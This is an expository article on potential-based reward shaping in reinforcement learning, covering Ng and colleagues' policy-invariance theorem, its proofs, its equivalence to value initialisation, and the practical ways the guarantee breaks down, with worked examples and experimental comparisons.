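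In a Q-learning agent, old penalties can be harder to get rid of than old bonuses. If a leftover bonus makes an action look better than it is, the agent takes the action and the results lower the estimate, but a leftover penalty makes the agent avoid the action, so the estimate isn't corrected. In the driving example, the lane penalty reduced the value of moving over to 97.6, just below the 98 for staying in the lane. If the designer removes the penalty, moving over is worth 99.6 again, but the car's estimate is still 97.6. With a learning rate of 0.1 and average outcomes, the car would have to move over three times through random exploration before the estimate rose above 98. If the designer has been phasing out random actions along with the penalty, that may never happen.

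## Potential-based shaping and why it leaves the best behaviour unchanged

A designer who fades out a bonus has to decide how far to shrink it, and the safe level depends on the environment. Ng and colleagues described a bonus that can stay in the reward at full strength until training ends. The designer gives every state a number, and on each step the agent receives the change in that number as its bonus. An agent that moves forward and then back loses the bonus it gained.

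The number is the potential, Φ(s), and it usually expresses how promising the designer thinks the state is. For a step from state s to state s′, the shaping reward is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor of the task. The theorem of 1999 is that if F has this form, every policy that is optimal for R + F is also optimal for R, and every policy that is optimal for R is also optimal for R + F. This is policy invariance. Φ can be any function of the state, however inaccurate or large. The designer doesn't need to know the transition probabilities either.

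The word "potential" comes from physics, and *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) works out the parallel in detail. Φ is analogous to height. A hiker who climbs from a valley to a hut gains the same height by any path, and one who walks in a circle gains none.

### Why the shaping rewards add up to a constant

Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The shaping rewards alone contribute this to its return:

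[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁). The second, once multiplied by γ, contains −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens to every later potential except the last, and after T steps the sum is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as T grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). The agent does not choose its starting state, so every policy's return changes by this same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. Without discounting, the first term does not shrink, so the argument holds only if every run ends at the same potential, usually zero.

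In his talk on Ng and colleagues, Klassen used potential-based shaping to fix the cyclist's bonus of 3. He gave the four squares potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and gave the goal a potential of 9. A move forward between squares now earns −1 + 3 = 2, and a move back earns −1 − 3 = −4. A loop of one step forward and one step back therefore earns −2, the same as with no bonus.

| Ride from the first square | Task reward | With a plain bonus of 3 | With the change in potential |
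|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| Ten loops first | 77 | 116 | 86 |
| A thousand loops first | −1,903 | 1,106 | −1,894 |

The last column is always 9 above the task reward, which is the difference in potential between the goal and the first square. Both bonuses give the cyclist the same encouragement on the direct ride, and they differ only when it turns round.

The γ in the formula matters when the task has discounting. At γ = 0.99, the first step forward gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 3 = 2.97, and the step back gives −3. The step back comes one step later, so its reward is discounted to −2.97 and the two cancel. If the designer left out the γ and used Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the step forward would give 3 and the step back would still be discounted to −2.97, leaving a small net gain on every loop.

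People sometimes state the result as "loops earn no shaping reward", which Bahrpeyma points out is too strong. If we lower all the cyclist's potentials by 9, so that they run from −9 at the start to 0 at the goal, the shaping rewards for one loop at the start add up to about 0.18 at γ = 0.99. But looping forever earns a total discounted shaping reward of 9, the same as riding straight to the goal, so looping can change how quickly the cyclist collects this total but cannot increase it.

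### The same result from the action values

Another proof works directly on action values. Write Q\* for the action values under the best possible policy. They satisfy the Bellman equation, by which the value of an action is the expected reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

Q\*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)]

Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and on the right also add γΦ(s′) and take it away again. Φ(s′) is the same for every next action a′, so it can go inside the maximum:

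Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The two potentials next to R are the shaping reward F. If Q′ stands for Q\* − Φ, the equation becomes

Q′(s, a) = E[R + F + γ max Q′(s′, a′)]

This is the Bellman equation for an agent that receives R + F. When γ is below 1, only one function satisfies it, so Q′ must be the optimal action-value function for the shaped problem. Its values in each state are the original ones minus Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every action, the best action does not change.

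In the cycling example, going forward from the third square is worth 99 under the task reward, and going back is worth 97. With the potentials that run from −9 to 0, the third square has a potential of −3, and the two values become 102 and 100, so going forward is still better by 2.

The identity holds for every policy, not just the best one. Replacing the maximum in the proof with the average over the actions a policy π takes gives Q′ = Q − Φ for the values of π by the same steps. This is useful because training usually stops short of the optimum. A policy whose return is 5 below the best under R + F is also 5 below the best under R.

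A plain bonus can leave the best policy unchanged and still distort how the other policies compare with it. With a bonus of 1.5, the direct ride remains best for the cyclist, but each needless loop lowers the total reward by 0.5 instead of 2. A policy that makes ten such loops therefore scores 5 below the best policy under the training reward, but 20 below it under the task reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking of policies, since practical algorithms often fail to find the best one.

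### A difference in value and value itself

The three-state environment from Marklund and colleagues, which scores a policy by its average reward per step, shows how much depends on the form of the bonus. In one version, the terminal goal gives a reward of 20 and the chance of leaving the common state is 1 in 50. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains that potential-based shaping also works for average rewards. For any policy, the potentials cancel from one step to the next, so the total reward around a loop stays the same. Over a long run, the potentials left at the start and end add almost nothing to the average.

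Suppose a designer knows the optimal values (0 for the common state, about 18.3 for the instrumental goal and 19.6 for the terminal goal) and wants to pass them on to the agent. She can use them as potentials, with no discounting, and add the change in value to the reward at each step. The agent then gets an extra 18.3 for reaching the instrumental goal, another 1.4 for going on to the terminal goal, and −19.6 for returning to the common state. It gets nothing extra for staying where it is. Or she can add the value of the current state to the reward at every step.

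| Policy | Task reward per step | With the difference in value added | With the value itself added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always move | 0.37 | 0.37 | 1.09 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the instrumental goal and stay there | −1 | −1 | 17.3 |

Adding the change in potential to the reward at each step leaves every average unchanged. Adding the potential itself uses the same information, but it makes the worst policy about sixteen times as rewarding as the best one, because the agent can collect 18.3 again on every step it waits.

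The size of the potentials doesn't affect the difference. If the designer multiplied them all by a thousand, the middle column would stay the same, because the agent would still lose on leaving a state whatever it had gained by entering it.

### What goes wrong with other bonuses

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which is easy to overstate. Suppose that F depends only on the transition (the old state, the action and the new state) and that it is not potential-based. Then there is some environment and some task reward for which the agent that maximises R + F ends up with a policy that is not optimal for R. In the words of the 1999 abstract, any other transformation "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made" about the problem. (Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is also harmless, but this isn't shaping in any useful sense.)

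So a bonus that is not potential-based can still be harmless in some tasks without contradicting the theorem. For example, the cyclist's bonus of 1.5 does no harm because the task reward subtracts 1 for each move. The designer who chose that bonus was relying on this penalty.

A result from Jenner and colleagues helps show why the converse is true. They prove that a bounded F must come from a potential if, for every state, it gives the same discounted total to all endless paths from that state. Any other bounded F therefore gives different totals to two paths from some state, say 10 to path A and 8 to path B. If the agent can choose between these paths and the task reward's return is 1 higher on path B, then B is better under the task reward, but A is better by 1 once the bonus is added.

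This construction requires freedom to choose the environment. Ng and colleagues' converse has that freedom because it covers a designer who knows nothing about the dynamics, so any state might follow any other. Real designers know more. Someone training an agent on a grid knows that it cannot jump between opposite corners, and may be unsure only about where the walls are. Jenner and colleagues show that such knowledge usually doesn't make other kinds of added reward safe. Potential-based shaping is still the only kind that is safe in all the environments the designer considers possible, provided that whenever two states can each follow a given state, different actions could lead to them.

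Complete knowledge of a single environment does leave more room. Skalse and colleagues work out exactly how much. In a known environment, a change of reward preserves the set of optimal policies if, and only if, somebody can assign a number Ψ(s) to each state so that

E[new reward + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every action, with equality for exactly the actions that were optimal before. The numbers Ψ are the new values of the states. Apart from this condition, the designer can make a bad action worse by any amount she likes, which potential-based shaping does not allow. But to use this freedom she has to know which actions are optimal, and if she knew that she would hardly need to train the agent.

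The theory also provides a quick way to spot a bonus that is not potential-based. The discounted total of a potential-based bonus must be the same for any two paths that connect the same two states in the same number of steps. The lane-change penalty of 2 from the driving example fails this test, because a car can stay in its lane for two steps, or move out and back, and end up in roughly the same place. Staying incurs no penalty, while moving out and back incurs a penalty of 2 + 2γ. By the converse, this penalty must mislead the car in some situation, and the case of the person walking unsteadily along the kerb was one.

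The same comparison shows that the guarantee limits what a designer can discourage. If the state records only the car's position, no potential can discourage weaving as such. A potential can make one lane more attractive than another, but it subtracts reward when the car leaves the better lane and adds it back when the car returns.

### Equivalence to better starting estimates

If shaping doesn't change which behaviour is best, it can only affect how the agent learns that behaviour. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) identified this effect for Q-learning by comparing two learners. One starts with a table of guesses Q₀ and receives potential-based shaping rewards as well as the task reward. The other receives only the task reward, but its table starts at Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). If both have the same experiences, their tables change by the same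 amounts throughout learning.

The proof goes one update at a time. Suppose the two tables have changed equally so far, so that the second learner's entries are still Φ(s) higher than the first's. Both now take action a in state s, receive the task reward r and reach s′. The first learner's error, which the learning rate multiplies to give the correction, is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

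The second learner gets no shaping reward, but its entries already contain the potentials, so its error is

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

Multiplied out, these are the same expression. The next change is therefore equal as well, and so are all the later ones.

With the cyclist's potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a learning rate of 0.1 and no discounting, both learners raise their entry by 0.2 after the first move from the second square to the third. The shaped learner's entry starts at 0, and its reward is −1 + 3 = 2, so the entry rises to 0.2. The other learner's entry starts at 3. Its reward is −1 and the third square has an estimated value of 6, so the target is 5 and the entry rises to 3.2.

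The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Most rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between action values. These include always taking the highest-valued action, doing so with occasional random actions, and the common "softmax" rule, which makes higher-valued actions more likely. Under any of these rules, the two learners would choose their next action with identical probabilities.

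Wiewiora concluded that when the states fit in a table, the designer may as well initialise the table with Φ and leave the reward alone. He thought shaping might still be useful where states vary continuously, because it works with any function of the state, including one that the agent's own representation could not express as starting values. His proof covers Q-learning, and he noted that it extends to several related methods. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that the result holds for every learning rule, particularly where a neural network replaces the table.

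Potential-based shaping is therefore unusual among designs that fold a signal into the reward, because a Q-learning agent behaves exactly as if the designer had kept the signal out and used it only to set the agent's initial value estimates. The designer also doesn't need a schedule for withdrawing the signal, since its influence fades as experience corrects those estimates.

### A baseline in policy-gradient methods

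Some algorithms keep no table of action values, and adjust the policy itself. REINFORCE, the simplest of these policy-gradient methods, runs an episode and then looks at each action the agent took. It changes the policy to make the action more likely, in proportion to the return Gₜ from that step to the end. In symbols, the average change follows

E[Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) Gₜ]

where ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in which to move the policy's parameters to make that action more likely in that state.

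If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, the potentials in potential-based shaping cancel as before, and the return from step t becomes Gₜ − Φ(sₜ). *Beyond Imitation* (2025) gives a short proof, for episodes without discounting, that subtracting a state's value in this way doesn't alter the average policy update. The probabilities of all actions in a state add up to 1, so an increase in one requires a decrease in others. If every action had the same return, these changes would cancel on average. Subtracting Φ(sₜ) changes the return by the same amount for every action, so it doesn't affect the average update.

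A baseline is a quantity that depends only on the state and is subtracted from the return. Practitioners use baselines because they can make learning less noisy. Suppose the agent picks action A or action B with equal probability, and A leads to a return of 12 and B to 10. In a standard policy with a single parameter for the preference between them, the update is half the return when the agent picks A and minus half the return when it picks B. The updates are therefore +6 and −5, which average 0.5 in favour of A, but an agent that has just picked B moves a long way in the wrong direction. Subtracting a potential of 11 changes the returns to 1 and −1. Both updates are then +0.5, so the agent moves towards A every time, at the same average rate as before.

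A potential of −1,000 would turn the updates into +506 and −505. The average would still be 0.5, but the agent would need a huge number of episodes to average out the noise. In either case, A is the better action and the algorithm moves towards it on average, so the potential changes only the amount of noise.

All of this assumes the algorithm uses the full return up to the end of the episode. Many algorithms cut the return short and estimate the rest. The potential of the state at the cut then stays in the sum unless the estimate accounts for it.

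### Choosing a potential

The best potential for fast learning is the optimal value of each state, V\*(s). Ng and colleagues noted that the optimal values of the shaped problem are then zero everywhere, which makes them easy to learn. The shaped reward for a step becomes R + γV\*(s′) − V\*(s). On average, this is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one, so an agent can choose the best action by considering only the expected immediate reward.

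The three-state environment works the same way, except that the best action earns the best achievable average instead of zero. Once the difference in value is added, a move from the common state earns 18.3 one time in 50, or 0.37 on average. A move from the instrumental goal earns −1 + 1.37, and a move from the terminal goal earns 20 − 19.63, so both also earn 0.37. Staying earns 0 in the common state and −1 at the instrumental goal. The reward at each step now indicates that the agent should move, even though the original reward for reaching the instrumental goal was negative.

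Nobody knows V\* in advance, so Ng and colleagues suggested approximating it, and tested this on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. The agent chooses one of four directions, and moves that way 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Each step gives a reward of -1, and rewards are not discounted.

From most squares, an attempt to move towards the goal makes about 0.8 squares of progress on average, so a rough estimate of the value is

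Φ₀(s) = −(distance to the goal) / 0.8

where distance is the number of squares across plus the number up or down. Ten squares from the goal, the potential is −12.5, and nine squares away it is −11.25. A step closer thus earns 1.25 in shaping reward and costs 1, a net gain of 0.25. A step further away costs 2.25 in all. With the random moves taken into account, an attempt to move towards the goal earns about zero, as it should if Φ₀ is close to V\*, while an attempt to move away loses about 2.

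Ng and colleagues compared learning with Φ₀, with half of Φ₀ and with no shaping. They included half of Φ₀ to test how much the potential's accuracy matters. It underestimates the distance to the goal at every square, but the agent still receives an average reward of about −0.5 for trying to move towards the goal and −1.5 for trying to move away, so it can tell good moves from bad ones immediately.

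In a further experiment, the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The state included the flags collected so far. If the job takes about t steps and its five legs are about equally long, an agent that has completed n of them, and is on average halfway through the next, has a value of roughly

Φ₀(s) = −((5 − n − 0.5) / 5) t

With t = 40, the potential is −36 at the start and −28 after the first flag, so the agent gets a single reward of 8 for each flag and nothing more for standing next to one it has already collected. Ng and colleagues also tried a more finely tuned estimate of the value, and reported that potentials based on distance or subgoals could reduce learning time substantially.

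The theorem doesn't guarantee any such gain. It also holds for the negative of the distance potential, which would reward every step away from the goal. By Wiewiora's equivalence, a Q-learning agent would then start with its highest value estimates in the far corner and would have to unlearn them. Even the sensible version can mislead the agent for a while, because distance on a grid ignores walls and the potential may be high at the end of a blind alley that runs close to the goal.

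Wiewiora also cited earlier results showing that an agent's starting value estimates affect how long it takes to first reach a goal. If the estimates are too low, this time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions, but if they are too high and the environment has no randomness, it grows at most polynomially. High estimates help because every place the agent tries turns out worse than expected, which pushes it towards places it hasn't tried.

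Bahrpeyma finds only partial theoretical accounts of when shaping helps. In one of them, from 2003, Laud and DeJong show that when shaping leaves few decisions between an action and the next informative reward, learning time depends on the size of a critical region of the problem rather than the whole problem. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* shows a limit on what shaping can do. Some bounds on how much an agent loses while it learns include the reward it must expect to give up on the way between the two states that are hardest to connect. Under fairly mild conditions, no potential can change this quantity by more than a factor of two in either direction. This is a worst-case measure, and an agent with a good potential may save far more time than that factor suggests on an ordinary task like the grid.

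## Where the potential-based guarantee stops

A potential-based bonus leaves the best policy unchanged because what the agent receives for entering a state is subtracted when it leaves. Some ordinary choices in setting up a task or writing the training code prevent this cancellation, leaving the agent with a plain bonus without the designer noticing. Even when the cancellation is exact, the theorem covers only the best policies, and training may stop before the agent reaches one.

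### The end of an episode

When an episode ends, no later step subtracts the potential of the final state, so the agent keeps it as extra reward. Suppose there is no discounting, and an agent in a state with a potential of 0 can choose between two endings. Ending A has a task reward of 1 and a potential of 0. Ending B has a task reward of 0 but a potential of 5, perhaps because it looks a lot like the goal. The training reward is 1 for A and 5 for B, so the agent prefers B.

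The standard remedy is to set every terminal state's potential to zero. With that change, A in the example would still give 1 and B would give 0. Bahrpeyma credits this condition to Grześ, who showed in 2017 that breaking it can change the solution the agent converges to.

Without discounting, the guarantee holds if all endings have the same potential, which is why the cyclist's goal could have a potential of 9. With discounting, a final potential Φ adds γᵀΦ to the return after T steps, so the amount added depends on when the episode ends. Suppose γ = 0.99 and every ending has a potential of 5. One ending gives a reward of 1 after 10 steps, and another gives a reward of 3 after 100 steps. Under the task reward, the distant ending has the higher discounted return, 1.11 against 0.91. The final potentials add 1.83 to the distant ending and 4.52 to the near one, so the shaped agent chooses the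 near one.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) extends the rule that terminal states must have zero potential to episodes that the training code cuts off after a fixed number of steps. Otherwise an agent close to the time limit can gain by moving to a state with a high potential, because the episode ends before the shaping reward for that move is cancelled out. Designers who learn the potential with a neural network have to set it to zero for terminal states in the code, since the network won't necessarily output zero there.

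### Mismatched discounts and clipped rewards

The γ in the shaping reward has to be the discount factor the agent actually uses. If the agent uses a different one, β, the shaping reward splits into two parts:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [βΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − β)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is potential-based shaping for this agent and is harmless. The rest is a plain bonus for being in a state with high potential.

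Suppose the designer writes γ = 0.99 into the shaping reward and the agent discounts at 0.9. In a state with a potential of 10, the mismatch leaves a bonus of 0.09 × 10 = 0.9 per step, so waiting forever is worth 9. If finishing the task gives a reward of 5, the agent will wait. If both discounts were 0.9, waiting would add nothing and the agent would finish.

Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *World Potential Model*, create this mismatch on purpose. They train language-model agents on long tasks, using a potential between 0 and 1 for how much of the task the agent has completed. Their shaping reward uses γ, but they add up rewards with a smaller discount, γρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. The potential of the situation k steps ahead then stays in the return with a weight of

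γ(1 − ρ)(γρ)ᵏ⁻¹

At γ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the potentials of the next three situations have weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Two attempts with the same outcome can therefore receive different credit if one made progress earlier. Zhao and colleagues intend this effect, and they acknowledge that their construction is not the classical policy-invariant one.

At ρ = 1 the intermediate potentials cancel, but the formula still includes the final situation's potential. Without discounting, an attempt that is certain to fail at 80% progress earns 0.8 from that potential. A gamble with a 30% chance of success and a 70% chance of no progress earns 0.3 × (1 + 1) = 0.6 on average. The training reward is therefore higher for the certain failure, even though the task reward is higher for the gamble.

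Clipping can also break the cancellation. Some training code clips every reward to the range from −1 to 1 to keep learning steady. Suppose an agent climbs three steps that each raise the potential by 1, then falls back to the bottom in a single step. Without discounting, the shaping reward is 3 in total for the climb and −3 for the fall. If the code clips the −3 to −1, the agent gains 2 each round and can again collect reward by going in circles.

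### Offsets and the agent's first steps

Adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state makes no difference to which policy is best, but it can make a large difference to an agent that has just started learning. At γ = 0.99, with a potential of −100 everywhere, an agent that stands still earns

0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1

on every step. Standing still forever earns 100 in total. Any other endless path earns the same 100, so the theorem holds.

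A new agent whose table starts at zero hasn't learned this yet. The first action it tries in a state earns 1, so that action's entry rises above those of the untried actions. If the action was standing still, the agent will keep standing still unless a random choice moves it. With an offset of +100, every step earns −1 instead, so the entry for each action the agent tries falls below those of the untried actions, and the agent eventually tries them all.

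Müller and Kudenko turn this into a condition. If every entry starts at Q₀, the first correction raises an entry only if

R + F > (1 − γ)Q₀

Useful shaping should satisfy this inequality for steps towards the goal and no others. They tested its importance on a 25 × 25 grid with the supposedly ideal potential, V\*, under which the best action earns zero and every other action earns less. The agent did not converge within 100,000 training steps when its initial estimates were 1, which made it try everything, or −1, which made it keep choosing bad actions. It learned quickly when they were zero, and most reliably when they were slightly pessimistic, at 0.01 below zero.

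In a deep network, setting the starting estimates is awkward, so Müller and Kudenko shift the potential instead. If an ordinary step has a task reward of r, they add this constant to the potential of every non-terminal state:

[(1 − γ)Q₀ − r] / (γ − 1)

In Mountain Car, where every step gives a reward of −1, the constant is −100 at γ = 0.99 and Q₀ = 0. This is the same offset as before, but here it helps because it adds 1 per step, which cancels the −1. The agent then gets a positive reward when the potential rises enough and a negative one when it falls.

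The shift causes a problem at the end of the episode. The terminal potential must stay at zero, so the step into any terminal state earns about −1 + 100 = 99, whether the agent has reached the goal or crashed. An agent that carries on instead collects the same 100 from the offset over a long enough future, one unit at a time, but an agent early in training sees only the 99. Müller and Kudenko therefore consider the method less suitable for short episodes and for tasks where it matters how the episode ends.

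Setting the terminal potential to zero also limits how large the other potentials can usefully be. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and the state next to it has a potential of 5, the shaped reward for the last step is 1 − 5 = −4, and an agent early in training learns to avoid the goal. If value estimates start at zero and there is no reward before the goal, Müller and Kudenko's conditions require all potentials to lie between 0 and 1.

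Some shaping rewards have the wrong sign whatever constant offset is added to the potential. At γ = 0.99, an agent that progresses from a potential of 50 to 50.4 receives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 50.4 − 50, or about −0.1. With negative potentials, an agent that slips from −50 to −50.4 receives about 0.1. Wherever potentials vary continuously, some changes are small enough to produce a reward with the wrong sign.

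### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential as the agent learns, for instance by estimating it from the agent's own experience. In 2012, Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem to potentials that change at every step. If Φₖ is the version in force at step k, the shaping reward has to be

Fₖ = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

The agent then receives the new version of a state's potential when it arrives and loses that same version when it leaves. The terms cancel as before and leave −Φ₀(s₀). The theorem requires bounded potentials in endless tasks and the usual terminal condition in episodic tasks.

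The potential subtracted when the agent leaves a state must equal the potential added when it entered. Suppose the agent receives 5 for entering a state, the designer then raises that state's potential to 8, and the agent loses 8 on leaving. Without discounting, passing through the state reduces the agent's total reward by 3. If the route through the state was better by 2 under the task reward, the agent will now avoid that route.

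Two papers appear to disagree about whether the guarantee survives when the potential changes during training. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, state, citing Devlin and Kudenko, that it does, so they keep retraining their potential throughout. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, say that the standard guarantee "no longer applies directly" if the potential changes together with the policy. Their potential would come from a network that estimates how much text a language model still has to write. They recommend training this network first and then freezing it, but have not trained a policy this way.

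The papers rely on different theorems. Zhang and colleagues start from the 1999 result, which they say assumes a fixed potential, the same discount in the task and the shaping reward, and a terminal potential of zero. A potential that changes with the policy violates the first assumption. Müller and Kudenko rely on the 2012 result, which allows the potential to change but requires its versions to match.

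Their algorithm doesn't quite match that result either. It trains the agent on a replay buffer, a store of past steps that the agent reuses. Whenever the potential changes, the algorithm recalculates the shaping reward of every stored step, using the newest potential for both states. Bahrpeyma points out that, until the next change, this is ordinary shaping with a fixed potential. The agent therefore faces a series of problems that all have the same best policies. If the algorithm updated the potential only for the state the agent enters and kept the old one for the state it leaves, neither theorem would apply.

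Each version of the potential is safe on its own, but neither theorem covers the switch between them. Suppose two actions in a state are worth 12 and 10 under the task reward. With a potential of 5, their shaped values are 7 and 5. If the potential rises to 8, the correct shaped values become 4 and 2, but the agent's estimates are still 7 and 5. Once the agent learns from experience that the first action is worth 4, the second looks better at 5 until the agent corrects that estimate too. If the potential changes again before then, the estimates may never become correct.

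Bahrpeyma also questions potentials that depend on the agent's own estimates or memory. The sums still cancel, but the reward for a step now depends on the learner as well as the environment. Any theorem about such a system has to treat the learner as part of the state, and Bahrpeyma argues that such a theorem does not establish invariance in the original environment. Freezing the potential avoids the question, but the potential then can't incorporate anything from the agent's later experience.

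### Potentials over actions

Advice is often about actions, such as "brake here", and a potential over states can express this only through the states that follow. In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan therefore let the potential depend on the action too. In their look-ahead version, the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the action the agent takes next. The same algebra as before gives Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a), but the quantity subtracted now differs between actions in the same state, so it can change their order.

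Look-ahead advice requires a change to the agent's choice rule as well as its reward. Suppose turning left is worth 10 and turning right is worth 8, and the designer recommends left by giving it a potential of 5 and right a potential of 0. After training, the agent's estimates are 5 for left and 8 for right. If it picks the action with the higher estimate, it turns right, because the advice lowered its estimate for left. The agent has to add the potential back when it chooses, which restores the values of 10 and 8. The same is true of later methods that convert arbitrary advice into potentials of this kind.

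### Bonuses for exploration

In some tasks, nobody knows which states are promising, so designers reward the agent for novelty. Random network distillation (RND), for example, gives a bonus for screens that a network cannot yet predict well, and the bonus shrinks as the screens become familiar. The bonus depends on the agent's whole history, so no fixed potential over states can reproduce it.

Novelty bonuses can also change which policy is best. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mentions the "noisy TV problem", in which an agent stays with a source of random events because the events never become predictable. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents with an RND bonus tend to seek out danger, a habit known as "dancing with skulls".

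Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM), from 2024, gives the agent novelty bonuses throughout an episode and subtracts them all on the last step, so they total zero whatever the agent did. This works only if episodes end and no bonus depends on what the agent does later.

Because of discounting, the final penalty that cancels a bonus must grow with the time between them. At γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 on the first step requires a penalty of about 2.7 after 100 steps and about 620 after 640 steps, the longest episode length at which PBIM had sped up learning. Episodes of Montezuma's Revenge can last 4,500 steps, and Forbes and colleagues observed final penalties of around 10¹⁹. Their PBIM agents almost immediately learned to stand still and never scored a point.

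Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) lets the designer spread the penalties that cancel the bonuses over the episode, provided each bonus is cancelled exactly once and never in advance. Forbes and colleagues tested a variant that cancels each bonus after a fixed delay. A delay of zero cancels the bonus immediately, and a delay as long as the episode gives PBIM. Shorter delays did better in this game, and a delay of one step did best. With that delay, a bonus of 1 is followed by a penalty of about 1.01 on the next step, so the bonus has little time to guide the agent.

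Forbes and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require repayment. Action-Dependent Optimality Preserving Shaping (ADOPS) keeps separate estimates of task reward and novelty reward, and changes a bonus only if it would alter which actions look best. Write V and Q for the value of the state and of the action under the current policy, with E for task reward and I for novelty. The method calculates

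Ω = V_E − Q_E + V_I − γV_I(s′) − F

and adds a correction to the bonus F:

- min(0, Ω − ε) if the action is worse than the current policy on task reward, where ε is a tiny positive number
- max(0, Ω) otherwise

Suppose the current policy is worth 10 in task reward and 3 in novelty, for a total of 13. Another action is worth only 8 in task reward, but it earns a bonus of 4 and leads to a state with a discounted novelty value of 3. Its total of 15 would make it look better than the current policy. Ω is −2, so the correction lowers that total to just under 13. If the bonus were 1 instead of 4, the action would total 12, which is already below 13, so the agent would keep the whole bonus.

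Ng and colleagues' converse doesn't rule this out, because ADOPS uses information about which actions are best in the particular environment. It has to learn this, so its guarantee depends on how accurate its estimates are. The proof assumes exact values and a learning algorithm that doesn't settle on a policy when a slightly different one is clearly better. Early in training, the estimates are poor and the correction may well penalize the right action. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tried ADOPES, a version that phases the correction in gradually.

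The comparison on Montezuma's Revenge used 20 runs for most methods, 10 for each version of GRM and one for each version of PBIM. Another method in the comparison, PIES, reduces the bonus linearly, in this experiment to zero by the middle of training.

| Method | What happens to the novelty bonus | Final score against the plain bonus |
|---|---|---|
| PBIM | The agent repays everything on the last step | Never scored |
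| GRM | The agent repays each bonus one step later | Lower (p = 0.009 and p = 0.031 for two versions) |
| PIES | It fades to zero by mid-training | Lower, but not quite significantly (p = 0.059) |
| ADOPES | The agent keeps it unless it would change the best action | Higher (p = 0.038) |

The plain RND bonus has no guarantee, but it beat the three older methods that have one, although its win over PIES could be chance. PIES started well and got worse as its bonus approached zero, which suggests that the agent still needed the bonus. The evidence that ADOPES beats the plain bonus (p = 0.038) is weak, because it comes from a single game and is one of many comparisons. The evidence that ADOPES beats PIES is stronger (p = 0.0000024).

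### The same best policy, but different results

Montezuma's Revenge is an extreme case of a general problem. Two rewards with the same best policies can produce different agents, because training ends before either agent has found the best policy. The reward affects where an agent goes early on, which determines the experience it learns from. An agent that never reaches the first key learns nothing about the rooms behind it, even if shaping leaves the best policies unchanged.

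The guarantee is less reliable in practice when a neural network estimates the action values. In a table, adding the same constant to every action's value in a state is harmless, but a network has to learn the constant too. Suppose two actions are worth 12 and 10 in a state with a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the network has to learn −988 and −990, so a 1% error is about 10, five times the difference between the actions. Without shaping, the error would be about 0.1. Correcting one output also changes others, so an error in one state can spread to similar ones.

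Despite these limits, the guarantee has some practical value in robotics. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), Jeon, Heim and colleagues compared potential-based shaping with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot learning to run. Potential-based rewards sped up learning only marginally, but learning was much less sensitive to their scale, which made them easier to tune. This fits the theory, in which the scale of a potential doesn't affect the best policy.

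The 2026 study by Müller and Kudenko comes close to a direct test because it uses the same kind of learned score both as a plain bonus and as a potential. A vision-language model picks, from each pair of camera images, the one closer to a goal described in words, and a network learns from these choices to score individual images. An earlier method, RL-VLM-F, uses this score as the reward itself. For the comparison, Müller and Kudenko added it to the task reward as a plain bonus. In their own method, they map the score to the range from 0 to 0.9, so that it stays below the goal's reward of 1, and use it as a potential.

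Müller and Kudenko trained simulated robot arms on seven tasks, such as pressing a button or opening a microwave, with five runs per method. The potential-based version learned faster than the task reward alone on all seven, though only slightly on two. On the window and microwave tasks, the plain bonus did about as well as the potential. On the button, stove burner and light switch tasks, the plain bonus interfered with learning, which they attribute to wrong choices by the vision-language model. On the button task, the potential also beat a dense reward that people had designed with access to the objects' exact positions.

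The vision-language models were often wrong. On the button task, the model picked the right image 59% of the time. On the two tasks with only slight gains, opening a drawer and opening a door, it was right 48% and 49% of the time, about as often as a model that always picked the same image. One of the two models picked the second image in at least 80% of its answers on every task it judged.

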